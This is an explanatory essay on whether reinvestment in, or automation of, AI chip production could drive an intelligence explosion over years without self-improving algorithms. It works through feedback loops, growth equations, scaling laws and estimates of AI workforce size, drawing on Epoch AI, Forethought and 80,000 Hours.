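# Could growth in chip production alone drive an intelligence explosion?

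## Chips, algorithms and feedback loops

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence improves very fast because AI systems do the work of improving AI. The name comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

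Good's argument concerned design, and most later discussion has focused on design work that needs only a computer. In this scenario, AI systems find better ways to train AI systems, the resulting systems do this even better, and superhuman AI arrives within months, running on roughly the chips that already exist. But AI could also help make chips. A fast-growing number of chips might drive a different sort of explosion over years, even if improvements in algorithms were not self-reinforcing. Judging whether this is plausible requires knowing what the chips do, where they come from, and how researchers separate their contribution from that of everything else.

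### What an AI chip does and where it comes from

Today's leading AI models are neural networks. A neural network is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each unit in the network influences the others. Passing a question through the network, or correcting the weights after a mistake, takes an immense number of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done in parallel. AI chips are processors specialised for doing this arithmetic in bulk. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and Nvidia is the leading GPU designer. Google designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). In AI, "compute" means the amount of calculation such chips can do.

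AI chips differ so much in power that simply counting them is not very informative. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, converts them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. On paper, an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a coarse format that suits much AI work, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100e. Because the unit is based on specifications, it doesn't measure how much useful work the chips do. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li calculated that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps) grew 4.6-fold over one recent year, while 8-bit compute grew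 only 2.6-fold. H100e is still the most convenient measure of how much hardware there is.

Making a chip involves a long chain of companies. Nvidia or Google designs it. The Taiwanese firm TSMC prints the design onto silicon wafers in a factory called a fab, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines for the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. TSMC then packages the processor and memory together on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that a shortage of any one of wafers, memory or packaging is enough to hold up the finished product.

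A cloud or AI company must install the finished chips in a data centre, which typically needs about twice the chips' rated power once servers, networks and the building are included. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing fleet drew on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Installation also takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and about 16 million were in operation, assuming that a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to use.

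### Training a model and running it

AI companies use their chips for two jobs. The first is training, which creates the model. The developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images and other data, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next attempt slightly more accurate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that the main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In a shorter stage afterward, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematical problems. The result is a set of weights that the developer can copy onto as many chips as it has.

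Chips also run the finished model, for example to produce a travel plan when a user asks for one. This is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training does, but OpenAI alone serves around a billion users. For most of the past decade, improvements in AI came largely from bigger training runs. More recently, developers have also built reasoning systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and do better on hard problems when they get more compute at the time of use. More compute for inference therefore allows better answers as well as more of them.

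Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between running models and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments, and comparatively little to the final training runs of released models. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says AI chips in general are also split roughly evenly between training and running models. It concludes that tripling the stock of chips would triple the compute for training as well as the compute for running the trained models. More chips can therefore mean both more AI workers and better ones.

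### Putting chips and algorithms on one scale

Hardware accounts for only part of the improvement in AI. Bengio and colleagues name compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs, but forecasters commonly count data as part of algorithms. "Algorithms", or "software", then covers everything besides chips that determines how good a system is, including the network's design, the training method, the choice of data and the ways of using a finished model. In this sense, algorithmic progress includes both the move from older networks to the transformer, the design behind most current models, and the removal of bad training data.

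To compare the two sources, researchers ask how much compute a given improvement saves. Suppose a new training method reaches last year's level of performance with half of last year's compute. Its efficiency gain is then a factor of two. Effective compute, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it, is the compute actually spent multiplied by that gain:

effective compute = compute × efficiency of the algorithms

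If a developer trains its next model for the same length of time on three times as many chips of the same type, with algorithms twice as efficient, the model gets 3 × 2 = 6 times the effective compute of its predecessor. Six times the chips with the old algorithms would give the same result. The concept is useful because it treats chips and algorithms as interchangeable, which lets us ask what would happen if algorithms stopped improving and all the growth had to come from adding chips.

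Because the factors multiply and soon become unwieldy, people often count in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of a hundred. For example, OpenAI's computing capacity rose from about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase, or a little over one OOM.

The growth trend for compute is fairly clear. Bengio and colleagues report that the training compute of the largest models has risen about fivefold a year. Luke Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total stock of AI compute has grown more slowly, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, so the largest training runs appear to have been using a growing share of it.

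Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. Bengio and colleagues cite a range of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold a year for training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, but describes this guess as unstable. For running models, *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability. That price has fallen five- to tenfold a year for the best models, but much of the drop comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. The paper's estimate for algorithms alone, which attempts to exclude both effects, is about threefold a year. Chips have contributed more to recent progress than algorithms if the low end of these ranges is right, and less if Epoch AI's best guess is right, but nobody can yet say with confidence which is.

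The two factors also should not be treated as independent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues ran small training experiments to find the sources of past efficiency gains. They compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network. The same transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10<sup>15</sup> operations of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times that amount. When the team extrapolated to the size of real models, 88% of the total efficiency gain (measured in orders of magnitude) came from two innovations whose benefits grow with scale: the transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

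If that is right, some of the progress that people credit to new ideas came from buying more chips, and that kind of progress would continue in a world that had run out of new ideas but kept building chips. But the extrapolation is bold. The experiments stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and the conclusion concerns models trained with 10<sup>23</sup>, five orders of magnitude more. The result is a good reason to doubt that the contributions of chips and algorithms can be sharply separated, but it is weak evidence for any particular number.

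### Three feedback loops

AI could contribute to its own progress through algorithms or chips, and through chips in more than one way. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish three such feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI. The loops differ in what AI improves, and each has its own built-in delay.

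In the **software loop**, AI improves algorithms, which yields better AI, which improves algorithms further. The central example is an AI company in which AI systems do all the research and engineering. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, although refinements to an existing model can come much sooner. Whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating on its own is disputed.

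In the **chip technology loop**, AI improves the design and quality of chips. AI systems take over the research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the same number of factories then produces chips that can each do more calculation. Those chips train and run better AI, which does better chip research. Manufacturers need months to fit new technology into their fabs, and many more months to print enough new chips to make a difference. The wait depends a good deal on what is improved. A fab can often start printing a new Nvidia design without delay, but ASML has to build an improved EUV machine, and a chipmaker has to install it, before the machine can print anything.

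In the **chip production loop**, AI increases chip production, which yields more and better AI, which increases chip production further. In Forethought's example, robots fully automate the process by mining and transporting the raw materials and building and running the chip factories (fabs). The new chips then train AI that designs better robots. Robots are not strictly necessary, because AI could also earn the money that people and firms use to build fabs in the ordinary way. In both cases, the main delay is building new fabs, which takes years.

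Chip quality and quantity tend to rise together, so figures for chip output usually combine improvements in chip technology with growth in chip production. For example, Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the number of TPUs shipped by Google's supplier Broadcom rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their combined compute doubled. This implies that the average chip became about 20% more powerful, since 1.65 × 1.2 is roughly 2. Only the 65% increase in the number of chips is growth in production, and it counts as feedback only to the extent that AI caused it, through its earnings or its labour.

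The delays make a large difference to how sudden an explosion could be. If a fab takes three years to build and each turn of the software loop takes three months, the software loop could run twelve times before the fab produced its first chip. This is largely why discussions of a takeoff within months are nearly always about software, and why 80,000 Hours allows five to 20 years for the loops that run through hardware and robots. A loop with a long delay can still be powerful if each turn adds enough. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also expect better AI to shorten the delays by finding faster ways to build things, including fabs. But that help arrives only as AI improves, so the first new fabs would have to be built at close to the present pace.

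## What an explosion from chip production alone would be

New fabs take years to build, so a loop that depends on them can't produce a takeoff within months, but some forecasters think it could produce one eventually. An 80,000 Hours essay sorts the people who have thought most about this into two camps. The "faster" camp expects the software loop to cause an explosion lasting three to 12 months. The "slower" camp thinks the software loop will contribute little, but that AI capabilities will still explode over five to 20 years as AI leads to more chips and more robots. The essay's example of a slower takeoff is GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI in which reinvestment in computer hardware keeps increasing AI's revenue and the automation of work.

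The chip production thesis is one part of the slower camp's view. It is the claim that AI could make the number of AI chips grow so fast, for so long, that AI becomes vastly more capable within about 20 years, even if improvements in algorithms never become self-sustaining.

### What "no software loop" could mean

There are at least three ways for the software loop to be missing, and they leave very different amounts of work for the chips.

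In the strictest version, algorithms freeze. Nobody finds a better training method, and effective compute grows exactly as fast as compute.

In a milder version, human researchers keep improving algorithms at their own pace, without help from AI. This could still matter a great deal. A threefold improvement each year, which is within the range of current estimates, compounds to a factor of about 59,000 over ten years. These gains would speed up the chip production loop, but they would not be part of it, because they would happen whether or not AI led to more chip production.

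In the last version, AI does help to improve algorithms, but the returns are too weak to keep the process going. According to 80,000 Hours, this depends on whether doubling research effort, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms. Suppose it yields only half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4. The same chips can then run 1.4 times as many AI researchers, whose extra work yields a quarter of a doubling, then an eighth, and so on. These gains add up to one doubling, after which progress stalls. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a real example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The Xerox 914 photocopier technically triggered a positive feedback loop in photocopier research, but the loop died out almost instantly.

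The main authors mean this last version. Forethought argues that the hardware loops could cause an explosion even if the software loop is too weak to do so. 80,000 Hours is less consistent. Its summary table lists "minimal" algorithmic feedback for the slower camp, but according to its text, this camp thinks an algorithmic feedback loop isn't possible. Given the question it uses as a test, "not possible" probably means "too weak to sustain itself".

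This matters because a weak software loop amplifies the effect of adding chips. In the example above, doubling the number of chips also doubles the number of AI researchers, which sets off the same dwindling series and eventually makes the algorithms twice as efficient. Effective compute quadruples, instead of doubling as it would with frozen algorithms. More generally, if AI does all the research and nothing else slows it down, the effect depends on *s*, the number of doublings of efficiency that come from doubling the research effort. When *s* is below one, each doubling of chips eventually yields 1/(1 − *s*) doublings of effective compute. At *s* = 0.8, one doubling of chips would raise effective compute 32-fold. Although the software loop could never have started an explosion by itself, it would be odd to call the result an explosion from chips alone.

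The thesis therefore has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, chips are enough even with frozen algorithms, so they are enough in all three versions. In the weak form, chips are enough only with a lot of amplification. The thesis is then still true in its intended sense, but it depends on how well AI can do AI research, which it was supposed to avoid.

### More chips, by two routes

The thesis is about the number of chips, and it assumes their quality changes only as it would under human engineers. The line between chip production and chip technology is blurry in practice because, as Forethought points out, AI research into manufacturing could let existing fabs make more chips. It seems most natural to count this as chip technology, since it comes from research, and to use "chip production" only for putting money and labour into more factories, machines and materials.

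In the **reinvestment route**, AI's earnings pay for more chips. 80,000 Hours imagines a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human professional, bringing in $20 or even $200 an hour. Its owner spends the surplus on more chips, which leads TSMC and its suppliers to expand. This works only while one more chip earns more than it costs. 80,000 Hours expects that to stop being true at some point if AI can't act in the physical world, perhaps once everyone has the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every tiny decision.

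In the **automation route**, AI supplies the labour, as in Forethought's example of robots that build and run the fabs. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics*, a 2023 literature review, described how AI that replaced all the labour in making computers could in effect produce itself, which might lead to exponential growth. It found no research that put a time frame on this.

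Economic theory offers some support for the automation route. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models of an economy in which AI can do essentially all work. Fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, dramatically raised the growth rate across these models. Automating research and development sped up the transformation but didn't reliably cause it. Most writing about intelligence explosions puts more emphasis on automating research than on automating production. However, the result applies to the whole economy, and it assumes that machines can do every job in production, which is the hard part to achieve.

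The two routes would probably overlap, since AI's early earnings could pay for the first robots. They are still worth separating because reinvestment fails if customers stop paying, whereas automation fails if robots can't do the work.

### The argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument as a list of premises so that readers could see exactly what an opponent has to deny. The same treatment works for chips:

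1. More chips make AI more capable, even without better algorithms.
2. More capable AI leads to more chips, either by earning the money for them or by doing the work.
3. Each round of this loop adds enough chips to keep growth from petering out.
4. The rounds are short enough, and the limits far enough away, for AI to become vastly more capable within about 20 years.
5. Therefore, chip production alone could drive an intelligence explosion over years.

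Premises 1 and 2 establish only that there is a loop. The photocopier had a loop too, so the argument also needs premises 3 and 4.

The conclusion is worded with "could" because the chip argument needs the same qualification that Chalmers attached to every premise of his own, "absent defeaters." A defeater is something that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent the outcome. Forethought likewise sets aside regulation and conflict when it estimates whether the loops would accelerate. Setting these aside matters more for chips than for software, since fabs take years to build and are hard to hide from a government that objects to them.

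### When growth counts as explosive

A short equation makes premise 3 precise. Let *C* be the number of working AI chips, all of the same quality:

dC/dt = kC<sup>β</sup> − δC

The left side is how fast the stock of chips grows. On the right, kC<sup>β</sup> is how fast the world makes new chips, where *k* sets the overall scale and β measures how strongly production responds to a larger stock. Doubling the stock multiplies production by 2<sup>β</sup>. β therefore combines premises 1 and 2, which concern how much more capable the extra chips make AI and how many more chips that extra capability brings about. The last term accounts for wear, since each year a fraction δ of the chips breaks down or stops being worth the electricity. 80,000 Hours gives chips a life of four to six years, so δ is around 0.2.

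Everything depends on whether β is below, equal to or above 1. Take a stock of one unit that initially produces 0.6 units a year and loses 0.2 to wear:

- **β below 1.** Doubling the stock doubles the wear but less than doubles production, so wear eventually catches up. With β = 0.5, the stock levels off at nine times its starting size.
- **β equal to 1.** Production and wear grow in step. The stock doubles every 1.7 years for as long as the equation holds.
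- **β above 1.** Production pulls further and further ahead of wear, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. (If the stock starts out so small that wear exceeds production, it shrinks away instead.)

To see how much acceleration matters, ignore wear and suppose that the first doubling takes two years and each later one is 20% shorter, which corresponds to a β of about 1.32. The second doubling takes 1.6 years and the third about 1.3. Ten doublings, a 1,024-fold increase, take

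2 × (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 8.9 years

With a constant doubling time, the ten doublings would take 20 years. Most of the difference comes late. With acceleration, the first five doublings take 6.7 years and the last five take 2.2. After four years, the accelerating stock has grown about fivefold, compared with fourfold at a constant doubling time, and it would be hard to tell the two apart using noisy sales figures.

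If the pattern continued, the stock would become infinite after ten years. Nobody expects that to happen, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) identifies a problem with such equations that is especially serious for chips. In the equation, every new chip starts helping to make other chips the moment it exists. In reality, its contribution takes time to go around the loop, and Ord calls this time the generation time. He shows that a loop with a fixed generation time can grow faster than exponentially, but can't reach infinity in a finite time. It could do so only if the generation time shrank towards zero.

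The construction delay would start to limit growth well before the model reaches infinity. In the example, the tenth doubling takes about three months. If a fab still took three years to build, the stock at that pace would have to grow more than 2,000-fold between breaking ground on a fab and getting its first chip. No plausible building programme would already have enough fabs under construction to supply that growth. The accelerating version of the thesis therefore requires faster construction as well as strong returns, so a high β measured today wouldn't be enough to establish it.

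Forethought doesn't set a minimum growth rate for an explosion, reasonably arguing that any choice would be fairly arbitrary. It also allows for an explosion without acceleration, in which AI progress becomes much faster than before and then continues at a constant pace. In the equation, a β above 1 gives an explosion in the strict sense, while a β of exactly 1 gives a looser kind if the doubling time is short. The looser kind could still transform the world, since a stock that doubles every 1.7 years grows a thousandfold in about 17 years.

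### Neighbouring ideas

Several older ideas about hardware are easy to confuse with this one. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote down equations that look similar but describe better chips. In this model, society spends a fixed sum each year on artificial computer scientists. Their research makes computing cheaper, so the same sum buys more of them the next year. Solomonoff supposed that 10,000 human-level machines cost $100 million and that society spends $10 million a year, and found that their number runs to infinity in about 11 years. (Solomonoff added that infinities of this kind usually mean that the equations have broken down.)

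Chalmers describes a similar scenario, the "speed explosion". If processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are AI systems running on those processors, then the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Both scenarios are examples of the chip technology loop, because compute grows through falling prices or faster processors. In the chip production loop, compute could grow even if each chip's price and performance stayed the same, because more money or robot labour would go into making chips.

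A hardware overhang is a large stock of chips that is already in place when a key algorithm arrives. The new AI could spread to all of them at once and improve very suddenly. In this case the algorithm triggers the gain, the chips don't multiply, and the gain comes only once. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that the developers of any promising AI would already be using about as much hardware as they could get, so little would be left over. That seems right, but it doesn't count against the chip production thesis, which is about chips that nobody has made yet.

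The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to the thesis in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom models the rate of improvement in intelligence as the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", meaning how hard the system is to improve. Hardware's recalcitrance could be low, because a project can buy much more of it, and because the world's installed capacity might grow quickly if demand from AI pushed up prices. The second reason is the supply side of the reinvestment route. Low recalcitrance means that chips are easy to add, which is like having a large *k* in the equation, but the added chips might not lead to still more chips. Bostrom also calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. An explosion over five to 20 years would be on the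 border between moderate and slow.

In an industrial explosion, robots build more robots and factories until the output of the whole economy takes off. The automation route would be part of this. The reinvestment route could run without an industrial explosion, but only for a while, by drawing money, workers and electricity away from other uses. 80,000 Hours says AI data centres use about 1% of electricity today, so ten doublings of the chip stock, at fixed efficiency, would take roughly ten times the entire current supply. A chip explosion of that size would have to become an industrial explosion, at least in energy.

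### Three hard cases

Emberson estimates that the world's AI compute has been doubling every seven months, much faster than the two-year doubling at the start of the example above. 80,000 Hours thinks the loop may already be operating, whether or not an explosion has begun, because the compute of the leading AI companies has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. But revenue and compute would also rise together if investors were paying for chips in the hope of later profits, or if better algorithms were bringing in most of the customers. Some of the growth also comes from better chips. Whether the loop is operating depends on how many of the new chips would not exist without the earnings or the work of earlier AI, and growth rates don't measure that. Investors can start a loop, but unless AI earnings eventually replace their money, the data-centre boom of 2023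 to 2026 will have been an ordinary investment boom.

Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, is easier to rule out, because it concerns the quality of chips and because people did most of the work. It did contain a feedback loop, since engineers design chips with demanding software and better chips run that software faster. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* lists this among its examples of positive feedback that never led to runaway growth. Doubling times didn't fall sharply, and even the steady pace required research effort to rise 18-fold after 1971. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions the same loop and suggests that AI software might be different because AI could take over a growing share of the work of producing its successor, whereas chip design tools only assisted people. For chip production,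 the corresponding share is how much of the financing, building and running of factories AI does. Moore's law shows that a loop in which this share stays small needn't accelerate, which counts against careless versions of premise 3.

In the last case, the world stops improving its best model and makes chips until a billion copies are running. Would that be an intelligence explosion? Chalmers assumes that extra speed alone doesn't count as extra intelligence, and if speed doesn't count, it is hard to see why extra copies should. Ord would call this case a labour explosion. 80,000 Hours, however, is willing to use the word "superintelligence" for AI systems that are about as smart as people but think faster, copy themselves and coordinate better. Solomonoff argued in an afterthought that a machine with many times the capacity of one human would exceed a human's scientific output by a far larger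 multiple, because its parts could share everything they know, while human scientists have to talk to each other.

"Labour explosion" seems a better description, unless the billion copies can together do things that a million could not. The case still matters to the argument, because a billion digital workers could earn enough money and direct enough construction to keep premise 2 true without any of them getting smarter. But it is less likely than it looks. Even with frozen algorithms, a developer with that many chips could use some of them to train a larger model, and would have little reason not to unless larger models had stopped being better.

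### All three loops at once

Forethought thinks the software loop will probably start first, followed by chip technology and then chip production. It expects the earlier loops to still be running when the later ones begin, so chip production wouldn't act alone. By the time robots were building fabs, AI would probably also be designing the chips and the training methods. Even if the software loop had stalled, it might pick up again, because new hardware creates room for algorithms that suit it. Forethought therefore calls an explosion that needs chip production a "full-stack" explosion, which includes all three loops.

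An explosion from chip production alone is therefore an idealisation. It is useful mainly if chip production turns out to be enough on its own. In that case, the real combination of loops should be faster, and the dispute over the returns to software research becomes less important.

Chip production could still be important even if it would not be enough by itself. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled two kinds of feedback loop, one between fields of research and one in which higher economic output pays for more research. They found that growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of the loops overcomes diminishing returns. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Because the simulation fully automates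 software research, it isn't evidence that chips alone would be enough. But the general result suggests that a chip production loop too weak to cause explosive growth by itself could still do so in combination with other loops.

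## Whether more chips make AI more capable when algorithms stand still

If algorithms stop improving but the number of chips keeps growing, an AI developer could use the extra chips to train a larger model, let the model think longer about each question, run more copies of it, or run each copy faster. Only larger training runs change the model itself, while the other uses get more work out of an existing model.

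### What a developer gets for ten times the chips

Training compute depends on the size of the network and the amount of text it learns from. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) approximates it as six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). The usual recipe, known as Chinchilla scaling, increases network size and text in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a developer would therefore train a network about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text, since 3.2 × 3.2 is roughly 10.

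The larger network also takes more computation to run, because writing one token takes about two operations per weight. Additional chips can provide both more AI workers and smarter ones, as 80,000 Hours says, but the smarter the workers are, the fewer of them the same chips can run. A developer with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies as before if it keeps its old model, or about 3.2 times as many if it switches to the better one.

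Longer thinking can partly make up for a weaker model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates which imply that 10 times the training compute is worth roughly as much as 9 to 90 times the inference compute. The estimates come from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, so this exchange rate could easily be off. If it is roughly right, a developer with many spare chips should use a good part of them for training.

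More chips do less for speed. A developer can spread a model over more chips so that it answers sooner, but the model still has to write one token at a time because each depends on those before it. Trammell (2026) makes a similar point about experiments in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. More compute allows more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of a very fast takeoff, a leading company runs a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed. But the forecast assumes specialised inference chips and big gains in algorithmic efficiency, which making more of today's chips would not provide.

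### Why equal gains take multiples of compute

A model's errors fall quite smoothly as its training compute rises. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law, and a common way to write it is

L = L<sub>0</sub> + aC<sup>−b</sup>

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. C is the training compute, and *a* is a constant that sets the scale. L<sub>0</sub> is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent *b* determines how quickly the rest, the avoidable loss, shrinks as compute grows. Every time compute grows by a given factor, the avoidable loss falls by the same percentage.

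The transformer experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave an L<sub>0</sub> of 1.9 and a *b* of 0.093. With that exponent, doubling compute removes about 6% of the avoidable loss. Ten times the compute removes 19%, a hundred times removes 35% and a thousand times removes 47%. Going from a hundred to a thousand times takes 100 times as much additional compute as going from one to ten, but reduces the loss by less. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. An earlier study with different data found an exponent of 0.154, which would lower this to about 90 times.

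Few users care about loss itself, so this is less discouraging than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and report that it rises in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. By their figures, each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points and each tenfold increase adds about 15. Equal gains therefore require more and more compute, but there is little sign of a ceiling so far.

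The length of the tasks that AI can complete is a more tangible measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examined how time horizon changes with training compute when algorithms stay the same. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each include several sizes trained with almost the same methods. Time horizon grew as training compute to the power 0.454, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. At that rate, ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

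This is probably the most direct evidence for the premise, but it is limited. It comes from two model families, and the team inferred the Qwen time horizons from other benchmarks rather than measuring them. Returns also showed signs of diminishing among the largest models. Still, both families followed much the same line, as one would expect if extra compute had a dependable effect of its own.

### Ten years per jump

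Forethought expresses AI progress in "GPT-sized" jumps, such as the one from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to GPT-3 a year later, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It equates about 13 OOMs of effective compute with four such jumps and about six OOMs with two, so one jump takes roughly three OOMs, or a factor of a thousand. With algorithms frozen, all of this has to come from chips. If compute grows by a factor *g* every year, and the largest training run always gets the same share, a jump takes

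log(1,000) / log(*g*) years

If compute doubles every year, a jump takes ten years, because ten doublings multiply compute by 1,024. If it triples every year, a jump takes 6.3 years. Doubling is the fairer assumption for chip production alone. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of AI chips produced is doubling about once a year, and total compute has grown faster than that partly because each new generation of chips is better.

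Based on the time horizon results, a thousandfold increase in training compute would lengthen the tasks AI can complete about 23-fold, from an eight-hour working day to 184 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. That would be a very large change in what AI can do, but it would take ten years.

If algorithms stood still and chips doubled every year, AI would progress at less than a third of its recent pace. Forethought estimates that effective compute, which includes improvements in algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year, producing a thousandfold jump every three years. Without better algorithms, compute itself would have to grow tenfold a year to keep up that pace, and a thousandfold a year to produce a jump every year. Steady growth in chips at anything like today's rates therefore can't be an intelligence explosion. For chips alone to drive one, their growth rate would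 have to rise a lot.

If the first doubling of compute took two years and each later one took 20% less time than the last, the first jump would take 8.9 years and the second less than one, provided that factories could somehow be built that fast. On Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, each doubling of compute adds 4.5 points to the capabilities index. Growth through reinvestment would accelerate by itself if that gain more than doubled spending on new compute, which depends on how much the extra capability earns.

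A developer could also speed up the first jump by using existing chips differently. About 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If algorithms had stopped improving, most of the experiments that took up the rest would be pointless, and the final runs could grow almost tenfold without new chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could also take over a larger share. Going from 20% to 80% would quadruple their compute. Together, these two one-time changes would add about 1.6 OOMs, or half a jump.

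### More workers or smarter ones

More chips would expand the AI workforce much sooner than they would produce a GPT-sized jump. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run. It started from the roughly 480,000 H100e that OpenAI was using for inference, which could perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so these chips could generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's message counts suggested about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined these approaches to reach an estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

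It is hard to decide how many tokens make up a day's work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If each of GPT-5's tokens accomplished as much as a person's, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the human brain's computing power would have given only about 100,000. The 7 million figure is useful as a first attempt, but the interval spans a factor of 750, and the count covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

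Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, later estimated how many agents the whole industry could run on the chips that manufacturers could build with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 to 2027. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents working at the same time with the most capable models, or billions with efficient open models. Comparing this estimate with OpenAI's 7 million doesn't show how fast OpenAI's number is growing, because the newer estimate counts running agents rather than equivalents of a human working day.

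If OpenAI had a thousand times as many chips but the same algorithms, it could keep running the same model and have 7 billion workers instead of 7 million. If it moved to the largest model it could then train, it could run only about 32 times as many copies, or some 220 million workers, but each would be one GPT-sized jump better. The first outcome would be a labour explosion, while the second would combine a smaller increase in labour with a rise in intelligence that is modest for an "explosion".

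Trammell argues that a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing, whereas a second identical factory makes a second batch of goods. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Copies of one model also tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forum post, similarly suggests that even a great many AI systems that reason quickly but learn slowly might have little advantage over humanity in inventing a better kind of AI, and that nothing substantially new might appear until 2040–2050.

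Supporters of the thesis can reply that a developer would also use the extra chips to train better models. Doubling the compute for both training and inference would multiply effective AI labour by about four to eight, based on the exchange rate between the two. Trammell also allows that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time gain in coordination, and expects that developers could eventually train AI teams to think more diversely than human teams do.

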